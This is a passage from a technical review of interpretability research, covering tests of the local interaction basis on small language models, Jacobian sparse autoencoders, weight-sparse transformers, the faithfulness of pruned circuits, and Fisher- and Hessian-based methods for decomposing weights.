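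The experiments also don't test whether LIB achieves the theory's purpose, which was to find a description that stays the same when the weights differ but the computation does not. The proof of invariance covers exact linear changes to a layer, but separately trained networks can differ in other ways. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks on addition modulo 31 from the same random starts but with different learning rules. With ordinary training, the computation occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, it occupied about 254. Both versions used the same Fourier-based algorithm, so if LIB describes the algorithm and not the weights, it should produce nearly the same graph for both.

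## Tests of the local interaction basis on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB on two small language models, which represent far more information than the toy networks. GPT-2 small was trained on web text, and TinyStories-1M, which has about a million parameters, was trained on simple short stories. Both have the same architecture, including LayerNorm.

| | GPT-2 small | TinyStories-1M |
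|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 | 8 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 64 |
| Data for PCA | 51 million tokens | 99% of the TinyStories dataset |
| Data for the Jacobians | 512,000 tokens (500 sequences) | 10 million tokens (50,000 sequences) |
| Jacobian tokens per stream dimension | about 670 | about 156,000 |

Most of the computation goes into the Jacobians. For GPT-2 small, 500 sequences took about 24 hours on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 50,000 sequences would take about 2,400 hours.

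### Four directions for position

The four highest-ranked LIB directions in GPT-2 small represent a token's position in the text, which explains about 97% of the variance along them. The first direction marks whether the token is the first one, and the second grows steadily with position. The third and fourth rise and fall like sine waves, which matches a helix that others had found in GPT-2's position vectors. The pattern is similar in most layers.

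These directions also account for the few edges the researchers could explain. Across the attention layer, the first two directions connect strongly to most output features, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. In the LayerNorm steps, most features connect to just one feature in the next layer. The exception is the variance, which every feature affects, and the first-token direction affects it most. This is also expected, because GPT-2 gives the first token an unusually long vector.

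The graph therefore shows some true things about GPT-2, but they were known before, and PCA finds nearly the same positional directions.

### The other directions

To interpret the remaining directions, the researchers looked at text on which each one had its highest, lowest and intermediate values. The results for feature 109 at the start of block 6 were disappointing, which was typical. Its highest values fall mostly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a particular graphics card, and some fall on surnames that begin with H. Its lowest values fall mostly on the token "cos". Neither pattern explains the text with intermediate values, so an explanation based only on the extremes would be wrong.

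Feature 105 was somewhat easier to interpret. It peaked on the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also responded to text that did not fit this pattern. Of three more features drawn at random, two had no clear meaning. The third had its most negative values on words about watching, but that did not explain its other values.

PCA directions were about as hard to interpret as those of the local interaction basis. The researchers judged this by eye on a small number of features, without a score or a blind comparison, so they could have missed a modest difference between the two bases. They would probably have noticed a large difference, which is what they had hoped for.

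### How many edges the models need

Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the weakest edges in one step of the network at a time, as long as the loss stayed within 0.1 of the original. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in either basis.

A step that links 768 features to 768 others has 589,824 possible edges, so keeping 5 to 20% of them still leaves about 29,000 to 118,000. The modular addition network needed only 133 edges across attention, or 0.8% of those possible, under a stricter limit. In GPT-2 small, the attention and feed-forward edges were too dense to interpret by hand.

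The limit of 0.1 is also generous. It lets the model's typical probability for the correct next token fall by about 10% when only a single step is thinned out. The researchers call the limit arbitrary and use it only to compare the two bases. It isn't equally strict for both models. Lucius Bushnaq, lead author of both LIB papers, argues in his online notes, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that the same rise in loss harms a model more if its loss is already low.

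LIB's advantage over PCA in GPT-2 small was slight and noisy. It needed fewer edges than PCA in some early attention layers and in most feed-forward layers. In TinyStories-1M, it needed fewer in every attention and feed-forward layer. Results for the LayerNorm steps were mixed, but these steps are very sparse in both bases. Apollo Research's summary is more negative than the paper, describing the gain as slight for TinyStories-1M and absent for GPT-2 small.

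The researchers did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because they thought even the best plausible result would be too weak. If LIB raised the share of removable edges from about 80% to about 90%, it would halve the number of remaining edges but still leave tens of thousands in each step. They did not expect this to make a different kind of interpretability work possible.

They also found no evidence of modules in either model's graph. The positional features connect to a large part of the graph, but they are not enough to explain the lack of modules, because the rest of the graph is dense too. Under the researchers' ideal definition, modules that communicate only through a handful of shared features would still count as modules.

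### Superposition as the explanation

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that superposition broke their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions, though they present this as speculation.

A small example shows how superposition could produce both the unreadable directions and the dense edges. Suppose a layer has two whitened activations, and for each input the next layer depends on only one direction in their plane. That direction is at 0 degrees for a third of the inputs, 60 degrees for another third, and 120 degrees for the rest. Three features therefore share two dimensions.

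LIB computes its axes from the average of JᵀJ, which is half the identity matrix here. Because the eigenvalues are equal, LIB can return any perpendicular pair of axes, and at least two of the three features will be mixtures of both axes.

The example also shows that superposition alone doesn't make edges dense. Across a linear step, LIB's edges stay one-to-one no matter how many real features the space represents. They become dense only when the Jacobian varies between inputs. Superposition makes this likely in a feed-forward layer, where different features activate different neurons, but other things could also cause it.

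The 2024 tests can't confirm that superposition is the cause, because they include no basis with more directions than the layer has dimensions. A direct test would train dictionaries of one, two, four and eight times the layer's width by the same procedure and run the same edge test on each. If superposition is the cause, the number of edges needed per input should fall sharply once the dictionary is wider than the layer.

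### Saturated attention

A reader of Apollo Research's summary suggested another cause. LIB relies on derivatives, and the derivatives of softmax are close to zero when one score is far above the others. If two tokens' scores differ by 10, their attention weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005. A small change in the scores barely moves these weights, but a change of 20 could reverse them. LIB would then rank a direction as unimportant even though a large change along it would redirect the model's attention.

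Bushnaq doubted this. The team had also evaluated gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activations, with qualitatively similar results. Such a path can pass through the region where the scores are close and softmax responds, so it should pick up much of what a single derivative misses. Bushnaq added that two nodes that always communicate through a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit, although that bit may matter a lot.

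This answer is reasonable, but he gave no numbers. It also doesn't explain why the feed-forward layers had dense edges too, since they contain no softmax. Saturation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

### Too little data

GPT-2 small had about 670 Jacobian tokens for each dimension of its residual stream, and TinyStories-1M had more than 200 times as many. The gain was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that either its larger number of tokens per dimension or its smaller size could be the reason.

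Computing LIB for TinyStories-1M on only about 43,000 tokens would give it the same amount of data per dimension as GPT-2 small. If the gain over PCA then became noisy, lack of data would probably explain the difference between the two models.

Another check is to compute the basis on two separate halves of the data and see whether the directions agree. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does this for a physics model. Like LIB, it takes eigenvectors of an averaged JᵀJ, here computed from 8,000 events, and it keeps a direction only if it appears again in an independent part of the data. For LIB, the halves could disagree because there is too little data to separate unequal eigenvalues, or because the eigenvalues are equal and noise picks the axes, as in the three-feature example. With more data, the axes would settle only if the eigenvalues differ.

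Data can't explain the whole failure, however. TinyStories-1M had plenty, and its graph still had no modules or readable features.

### The independence assumptions

Unlike LIB, the global variant (GIB) does not assume that the Jacobians of successive layers vary independently. The researchers ran GIB on TinyStories-1M and got sparsity and graphs similar to LIB's, so this assumption is probably not the cause of LIB's poor results.

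Both variants assume that activations vary independently of Jacobians, and the comparison does not test this assumption. Checking it would be practical in TinyStories-1M. For each pair of an activation direction and an output direction, one would average the product of the squared activation and the squared derivative, then divide by the product of their separate averages. With 64 directions on each side, there would be 4,096 ratios per step. Ratios close to 1 would support the assumption, while ratios far from 1 would show that it fails, though not that the failure makes the edges dense.

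### Averages over all inputs, and the choice of basis

LIB uses one basis for every kind of text. A language model may use different parts of its network to close a quotation and to continue a list of numbers, and averaging over both could make two simple computations look like one complicated computation. Running LIB on a narrow set of texts would test this. Sparse edges there would suggest that using one basis for all text is the problem, but they would not rule out superposition, because narrow text also contains fewer features, which might fit into the available dimensions.

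Another possibility is that a good ordinary basis exists but LIB fails to find it, as it did with the two correlated ReLU inputs, because its rotation is only a guess for nonlinear layers. One could search for a better rotation directly by adjusting the axes of TinyStories-1M to minimize the number of edges needed. If the search found much sparser edges, the problem would be LIB's method, not the idea of using an ordinary basis.

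A failed search would be hard to interpret, because it might fail either because no sparse basis exists or because the optimizer got stuck. In a discussion under the forum post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a researcher who had tried to optimize a similar measure of influence for sparsity, in a project on dividing up weights, described it as brittle and painful to train.

### Features that fit no basis

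Bushnaq later suggested a reason why even a basis with more directions than dimensions might not be enough. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is then a combination of the 50 attributes. Some parts of the model use the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants, while others use the size direction, which they may also use for houses.

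If the nodes of the graph are the 1,000 animals, a part of the model that reads size has small links to all of them. If the nodes are the 50 attributes, a part that reads "elephant" has links to all 50. Using all 1,050 as nodes counts everything twice, because the animals already add up to the whole activation and so do the attributes. Halving every value would make the sum correct, but each part of the model would then appear to get half of its input from the wrong kind of node.

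A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units, since this model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that some parts of the model still read the elephant direction specifically, and that a graph of attributes would hide them. His example is a thought experiment, but he guesses that such cases are common because a language model seems to consist of many circuits, and he sees no reason for them to share a basis.

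One could test Bushnaq's account with LIB itself by computing a separate basis for each attention head in a layer, using only the Jacobian to that head. The account would gain some support if each head had sparse edges in its own basis but dense ones in the shared basis.

### What came after

Bushnaq and colleagues said they wanted to extend LIB to overcomplete bases to handle superposition. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a version or repeated the LIB test on other language models. The negative result comes from tests on two small models with one team's code.

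*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) describes the method most similar to LIB. Both methods start at the output and work backward, fitting each layer's features to those of the next layer, but this one learns 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, with 32 active on any token. The paper applies it to eight language models, including GPT-2 small. The first phase of training measures errors in the layer's original coordinates, so the method lacks LIB's guarantee that the features stay the same under a linear change of the activations.

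Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, kept only the directions to which the output is most sensitive, 1,536 of 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, and then learned an overcomplete dictionary within them. This worked slightly better than the same dictionary on unmodified activations when very few features could be active, but no better when more could. They describe the best way to combine sensitivity with dictionary learning as an open problem. Derivatives of opposite sign can cancel in their sensitivity measure, because it averages the Jacobian J itself, whereas LIB averages JᵀJ.

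LIB's whitening step seems to be useful on its own. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports that whitening the activations first makes sparse autoencoder features more interpretable. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains directly for sparse interactions, the other new element of LIB.

Bushnaq moved from analyzing activations to analyzing weights. He argues that if different circuits use different bases, it is better to split the weights into simple circuits first, then find the features from the directions those circuits read and write.

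## Experiments with other methods that seek sparse interactions

LIB left tens of thousands of edges in each step of GPT-2 small, so we can't tell from its failure there whether sparse interactions would make a language model easier to understand. Other researchers have trained for sparse interactions directly, either by training the features that describe an existing model or by training a new model in which most weights are zero.

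### Features trained for a sparse Jacobian

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns the features of one layer without regard to how they affect those of the next. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders in pairs, one on the inputs x of a feed-forward layer and one on its outputs y. Each pair minimizes

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) · Σ |J_ij|

where x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions, MSE is the mean squared error, and J_ij is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. Each autoencoder keeps only the k = 32 most active features for a token, so at most 32² = 1,024 derivatives are nonzero. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives two ordinary autoencoders.

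A pair of autoencoders could lower this penalty without making anything sparser. Halving every output feature and doubling the directions that rebuild y from them halves all the derivatives but leaves ŷ unchanged, just as halving a and doubling b leaves y = a·b·x unchanged. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by resetting those directions to length 1 after every training step.

They tested the method on Pythia, a family of small language models. In the 410-million-parameter version, λ = 0.5 gave the best compromise. The derivatives were far sparser than with ordinary autoencoders, and replacing the real activations with reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more. Above λ = 1, the reconstructions got worse, mainly those of the layer's outputs.

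In one layer of this model, the median pair of features had an average derivative of about 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reached 0.40. Both features in that pair respond to the part of a word just before "'t", as in "didn't". But the new features were no easier to interpret than ordinary ones in an automated test, which scores how well a written description predicts where a feature is active.

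The penalty acts on the size of the derivatives, so it might shrink them all without making them sparser. Farnik and colleagues checked this with norms that depend mostly on the largest entries. These stayed about the same while the sum of absolute values fell, so most of the effect is real sparsity. They also checked whether derivatives predict the effect of large changes, which saturated attention had put in doubt for LIB. When they subtracted 1 from an input feature, whose typical value is 2.5, the derivative predicted the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs. This result covers only feed-forward layers.

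They also trained autoencoders on versions of the Pythia models with random weights. The derivatives were sparser in the trained models, and the penalty also helped more there. In a similar earlier comparison, the features of ordinary autoencoders looked about equally interpretable in trained and random transformers.

However, the comparison is sensitive to scale because it counts derivatives above fixed thresholds. If training only halved a layer's outputs, a derivative of 0.015 would fall to 0.0075, below a threshold of 0.01, although the layer would compute the same thing at a smaller scale. The check with norms compared only autoencoders with and without the penalty, so differences in scale could explain part of the gap between trained and random models.

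### An independent test

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested Jacobian autoencoders much as Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB, but they measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original as they removed more edges, instead of fixing a limit on the loss. The score is the area under the curve of this error against the number of edges kept, so lower is better.

Jacobian autoencoders are designed to make interactions sparse, but their total score was only 8.5% better than that of ordinary autoencoders on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They did better in the two middle layers, by 24.5% and 9.6%, but worse in the first and last.

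Fillingham and colleagues also propose the Staircase autoencoder, in which each layer reuses the features of all earlier layers and adds new ones. Whether it makes interactions sparser depends on how one counts them. The table compares it with ordinary autoencoders across each block of the toy model.

| Block | Possible edges, as a multiple of the ordinary number | Score | Score per possible edge |
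|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7% better | 53% better |
| Second | 6 | 65% worse | 73% better |
| Third | 12 | 107% worse | 83% better |
| Fourth | 20 | 126% worse | 89% better |

In the fourth block, the Staircase design's absolute score is more than twice as bad, but its relative score shows the largest improvement because it is divided by twenty times as many possible edges. Fillingham and colleagues warn that inactive features can inflate the relative score and that the absolute score can favor small, densely connected dictionaries. In GPT-2 small, where the relative score improved by 38.7%, they ran a blind comparison of 1,000 features from each design. Human judges preferred the ordinary features 348 times and the Staircase features 342 times, with no preference in 310 cases.

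### Models with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Since each nonzero weight is an edge, the interactions are sparse by construction.

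This training also removes much of the gauge freedom, because rotating the value axes inside an attention head usually turns zeros in the weight matrices into nonzero numbers. Reordering or rescaling the axes doesn't change the number of zeros, so those freedoms remain.

To measure how simple the resulting computations are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quote to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing every activation outside the circuit with its average. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with a similar loss on the training distribution. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

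The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. A second circuit counts open brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers had not used these inputs to find the circuit.

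With the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero produces smaller circuits but raises the model's loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to reach frontier capabilities.

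Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in the feed-forward layers have a meaning across all text, not just on one task. They removed a weight, collected the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. One sparse model, for example, has a weight that matters near speech words such as "called" and "shouted". To pass, a rule had to apply to at most half of the tokens and keep working on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied also had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25%.

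In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had such a rule, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense version of the story model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Most weights in the sparse models still had no such rule, and the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

These models don't isolate the effect of sparse interactions either. Gao and colleagues also forced three quarters of the activations at each node location to zero, and found that sparser weights made the residual stream sparser. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited only the activations. In their model, 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer are active for any token. A language model described these neurons, and its descriptions predicted where they were active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for a dense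 model with the same loss, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, and 50% for guessing. Sparse activations can therefore make neurons much easier to interpret without any constraint on the weights.

### Sparse circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori repeated the experiment on small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a girl should end in "when" and one about a boy in "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she".

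The circuits for real tasks could mislead too. In one circuit, an attention head attended equally to every token, although the full model uses that head to find the name. Drori also pruned one model 100 times on sentences in which two people always had opposite genders. Many of the 77 successful circuits chose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. They failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81%.

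Pruning methods can discard nodes that matter when their effects cancel. If one node adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone would change the output. A method that searches over thousands of nodes can find combinations whose removal produces almost any behavior. A commenter who works on splitting weights into parts suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove, and accepting a circuit only if it still works whatever the adversary chooses.

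Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not sparse training itself. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Averages might have given more faithful circuits but required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The predicted error on long lists can't be an artifact of pruning, since the complete model also makes it.

Transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained to imitate feed-forward layers, raise a similar problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares the derivatives of transcoders with those of the layers they imitate, using a similarity score that is 1 for an exact match up to scale. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the score was about 0.3. The features that closely match single neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, and the rest scored about 0.05. A transcoder can thus reproduce a layer's outputs fairly well while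 responding differently to changes in the input.

Transcoders that span several layers can also rearrange the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* limits the number of connections directly, but some features still did not match the direction that the computation used.

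### Is sparsity the right criterion?

Sparse interactions are attractive partly because, in theory, free directions in the weights allow some interactions to be missing. Farnik and colleagues also compare interpretability to reading a program, where a function with five arguments can be understood but one with 32,000 is nearly impossible to reason about.

However, a basis can make interactions sparse without revealing anything about what a network has learned. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix of random numbers has 10,000 interactions, but only 100 in the basis given by its singular value decomposition. Nonlinear layers generally can't be diagonalized this way, so sparse interactions there are better evidence that the basis reflects learned structure, especially if the interactions in a random network are less sparse.

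Several bases may also be equally sparse. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as the features of sparse autoencoders. If so, sparsity alone can't decide between them, but it could still rule out much denser descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues used it this way against PCA.

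The true computation might also be dense. In the modular addition network, each of the 113 possible answers depends on about ten features, which makes more than 1,000 links. The layer is still understandable because one formula, for the cosine of a sum, describes them all. A method that penalizes every link could disrupt such a pattern. Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

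A model trained to be sparse might also solve a task differently from a dense one. To address this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between it and an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the two models share some usable signals, but not that both models connect those signals in the same way.

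The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defends the approach differently. It argues that needing to train a new model is an acceptable drawback because zero weights guarantee that the interactions are sparse, with no small remaining links to account for.

### What controls can show

Running a method on a random network shows how much sparsity it produces when the network has learned nothing. If trained and random networks score the same, the sparsity is not evidence about what the trained network learned. The comparison should not depend on the overall scale of the derivatives. Even a clear difference shows only that training created some structure, not that the features describe it correctly.

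Comparing a learned dictionary with the same number of random directions shows how much of its score comes from its size. Korznikov and colleagues studied a model whose real units are known, because only eight neurons act at a time. They trained autoencoders and transcoders with 8,192 features each and compared every neuron's output direction with the closest learned one. The average similarity was 0.465 for autoencoders and 0.709 for transcoders, where 1 is a perfect match. With 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions, the closest match would average about 0.24, which is about half the autoencoders' score.

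Comparing methods at the same reconstruction error, or the same whole-model loss, rules out sparsity that comes from discarding information. A dictionary that ignores half of a layer's computation, for example, will usually have fewer edges. Gao et al. and Korznikov et al. both compared sparse models with dense ones of similar loss, which makes their gains more convincing. But the same outputs can come from different mechanisms, as the transcoders in the logical toy model show.

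A more direct test of the criterion would be to train Jacobian autoencoders on the model that Korznikov and colleagues built, whose units are known, and raise λ while holding the reconstruction error fixed. If sparse interactions are a good guide to the real units, the learned features should match the model's neurons more closely as λ rises.

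## Hessian and Fisher methods for finding important weight directions

Sparse interactions are indirect evidence of a network's parts. Other methods measure which changes to the weights alter the network's predictions.

### The Fisher matrix

Suppose a network gives each possible answer y to an input x the probability p(y), and let g_y be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix of that input is

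F(x) = Σ_y p(y) · g_y g_yᵀ

If the weights move by a small step δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

The first-order term is zero because the divergence reaches its minimum of zero at δ = 0. Averaging F(x) over the data gives the network's Fisher matrix.

For example, suppose a model with a single weight w answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) and "no" otherwise. The gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)x for "yes" and −px for "no", so F(x) = p(1 − p)x². At p = 0.5 and x = 1, F(x) is 0.25, and a step of 0.1 in w changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about 0.00125. At p = 0.99 and x = 1, F(x) is 0.0099, so the same step produces a KL divergence about 25 times smaller. Inputs on which a model is certain therefore contribute little to its Fisher matrix.

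A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so computing a gradient for each one is too slow. Dangel and colleagues describe the usual shortcut: sample an answer from the model's predictions and compute the gradient as if that answer were correct. Some researchers use the true answer from the dataset instead, but this gives a different matrix. In the example with p = 0.99, if the true answer is "yes", the squared gradient is 0.0001, about 99 times smaller than the Fisher value.

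For ordinary softmax predictions, the Hessian of the training loss equals the Fisher matrix plus a term containing the network's second derivatives. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) treats that term as zero at a minimum of the loss. This is exact if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers, and an approximation otherwise.

### Eigenvectors of a matrix too large to store

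The Fisher matrix of GPT-2 small has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and would fill about 61 petabytes. We can still find its eigenvectors, because we only need to multiply the matrix by vectors.

To multiply the Hessian by a vector v, we compute the gradient of the loss, take its dot product with v, and differentiate the result. This takes about as long as a few gradient calculations. For the Fisher matrix, we multiply each sampled gradient g by the number g·v and average the results.

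Power iteration starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 5, ten multiplications strengthen the first direction 1,024-fold relative to the second. We can then remove that direction and repeat the procedure to find the next one. This finds steep directions first, and the free directions are those left after we have found all the others. For a network with 50,000 nonzero eigenvalues, identifying the free directions this way would need 50,000 vectors, each with one entry per weight.

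Another approach is to compute all pairwise dot products of N sampled gradients. The resulting N × N matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix estimated from the sample, up to a constant factor. For 1,000 gradients it has only a million entries, but it can reveal at most 1,000 directions.

K-FAC, the approximation behind the interaction basis, makes the eigendecomposition small enough to compute in full, but it restricts each eigenvector to a weight change that responds to a single input direction and changes the output along a single direction.

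### A few steep directions

In trained networks, most eigenvalues of the Hessian and Fisher matrices are close to zero, and a few are much larger. Some must be exactly zero, because each input can add at most nine nonzero eigenvalues when there are ten classes. With 50,000 images, a network with a million weights therefore has at least 550,000 zero eigenvalues.

Engineers first used curvature to make networks smaller. Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 method, estimates that removing a weight raises the loss by half the curvature times the square of the weight. When weights interact, the sum of these estimates does not give the loss increase from removing several weights together. Suppose two weights have the values 3 and 1, and their Hessian has the rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). Removing the smaller weight raises the loss by 0.5. If we rotate the axes to the eigenvectors, the new coordinates are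 proportional to the sum and the difference of the weights. Setting the difference to zero turns (3, 1) into (2, 2) and raises the loss by only 0.01.

EigenDamage did this in each layer with the K-FAC eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues rotated the weight matrix, removed the rows and columns with the smallest estimated effect, and trained the remaining network further. They removed about 97% of the weights of a 100-class image classifier, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 65.2%. The best method that removed whole channels on the original axes reached 60.7% at a similar size. A K-FAC eigenbasis thus separates important from unimportant directions better than the original axes. Wang and colleagues wanted smaller networks and did not examine what the remaining directions compute.

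### One input at a time

Averaging the Fisher matrix F(x) over the data hides many weight directions that have no effect on some inputs. Because δᵀF(x)δ is never negative, its average is zero only if it is zero on every input. A direction δ that matters for French text but has no effect on English text therefore looks important in the average.

The eigenvectors of the average Fisher matrix can also mix separate computations. Suppose a network has two weights and two equally common kinds of input. All gradients have length 1, and they point along u = (1, 0) for the first kind of input and v = (0.6, 0.8) for the second. The average matrix then has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, so it has no free direction, although (0, 1) is free for the first kind and (4, −3) is free for the second. Its eigenvectors, (2, 1) and (1, −2), match neither u nor v, because they must be at right angles to each other and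 u and v are not.

To recover u and v, we can break up the Fisher matrices of individual inputs instead. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, look for vectors h_j in weight space and numbers W_ij ≥ 0 that minimize

Σ_i ‖F(x_i) − Σ_j W_ij · h_j h_jᵀ‖²

Here i indexes the inputs, j indexes the components, and each F(x_i) is first rescaled to the same size. W_ij measures how much component j contributes to processing input i. If several inputs have a large W_ij for the same j, the model's predictions on them depend on the same weight direction. Researchers read these inputs to guess what the component does. The 2026 journal version is titled *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*.

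Matena and Raffel found that the eigenvalues of single-input matrices also fell off quickly for a language model answering trivia questions. Keeping only the largest eigenvalue of each matrix gave components with an average similarity of 0.75 to those from the full matrices, where 1 means identical. Components from two runs on the full matrices that differed only in their random starting point had a similarity of 0.88.

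Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) breaks up gradients instead of Fisher matrices. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, compare the network's output on an input with its output on another input, chosen at random, and take the gradient of the distance between the two. Comparing an output with itself would give no information, because that gradient is always zero. They then learn two matrices that minimize

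‖∇D − V_out Λ V_in ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖

where ∇D is the gradient. V_in turns the gradient into one score for each subnetwork, which is the paper's word for a learned weight direction. Λ keeps only the largest scores, 10% of those in a batch, and sets the others to zero. V_out contains the directions, which rebuild the gradient from the remaining scores. A subnetwork therefore has to explain the gradients of some inputs while its score is zero on most others.

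Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) applies the same idea to the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats a mechanism as a vector in weight space that can be removed without changing the output on any input that does not use it. If one such vector stored the fact that the sky is blue, subtracting it would not change the answer to an arithmetic question. APD learns a set of vectors that add up to the network's weights. For each input, the few vectors with the highest gradient-based scores must reproduce the output, and a penalty keeps each vector simple. APD's first successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, checks directly that random amounts of the unneeded parts can be removed. The latest, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most (Bushnaq and colleagues,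 *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*).

These methods remove a whole component, which is a stricter test than the Fisher matrix provides. A zero eigenvalue of F(x) only shows that a very small step along its eigenvector has almost no effect on the model's output for one input.

### Recovering known structure

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks whose tasks consist of separate parts:

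- The first network stores five features in two dimensions and then rebuilds them. L3D found one subnetwork for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%.
- The second turns ten inputs into ten weighted sums through five hidden neurons. L3D found one subnetwork for each input, with an error of 6.4%. The coefficients read off from the subnetworks matched the true ones closely (r² = 0.92).
- The third has 30 inputs in six groups, and the inputs in a group are always active together. L3D had room for eight subnetworks. It used one for each group and left two unused.
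- The fourth squares each of five inputs in a network with four hidden layers. L3D again found one subnetwork for each input, but with an error of 32%. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that keeping only 10% of the scores was too strict for a set of five subnetworks.

They also moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time. This mainly changed the outputs that subnetwork was supposed to affect, even in the squaring network, though larger steps began to affect other outputs.

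The parts of these tasks are fairly easy to separate because each input, or group of inputs in the third task, is active only about 5% of the time. With ten independent inputs, about 78% of the examples with any activity have exactly one active input, so most gradients come from a single part. Grouping similar gradients might recover much of this structure and would be a useful baseline. In the third task, each group should need a rank-5 subnetwork, but rank-1 subnetworks explained the gradients nearly as well, so the fit does not show how many dimensions a part has.

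Matena and Raffel tested NPEFF on a transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance. They built it with Tracr (Lindner, Kramar and colleagues, 2023), which compiles a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program judged whether one simple statement follows from another, such as a statement about all members of a group and one about some of them. For each component, they checked whether the 128 inputs with the largest W_ij shared a concept that the program uses. This was true of 30 of the components when they used 32, and of 92 when they used 128. The test shows that the components group inputs sensibly, but it doesn't compare their weight directions with the weights that carry out each step of the program.

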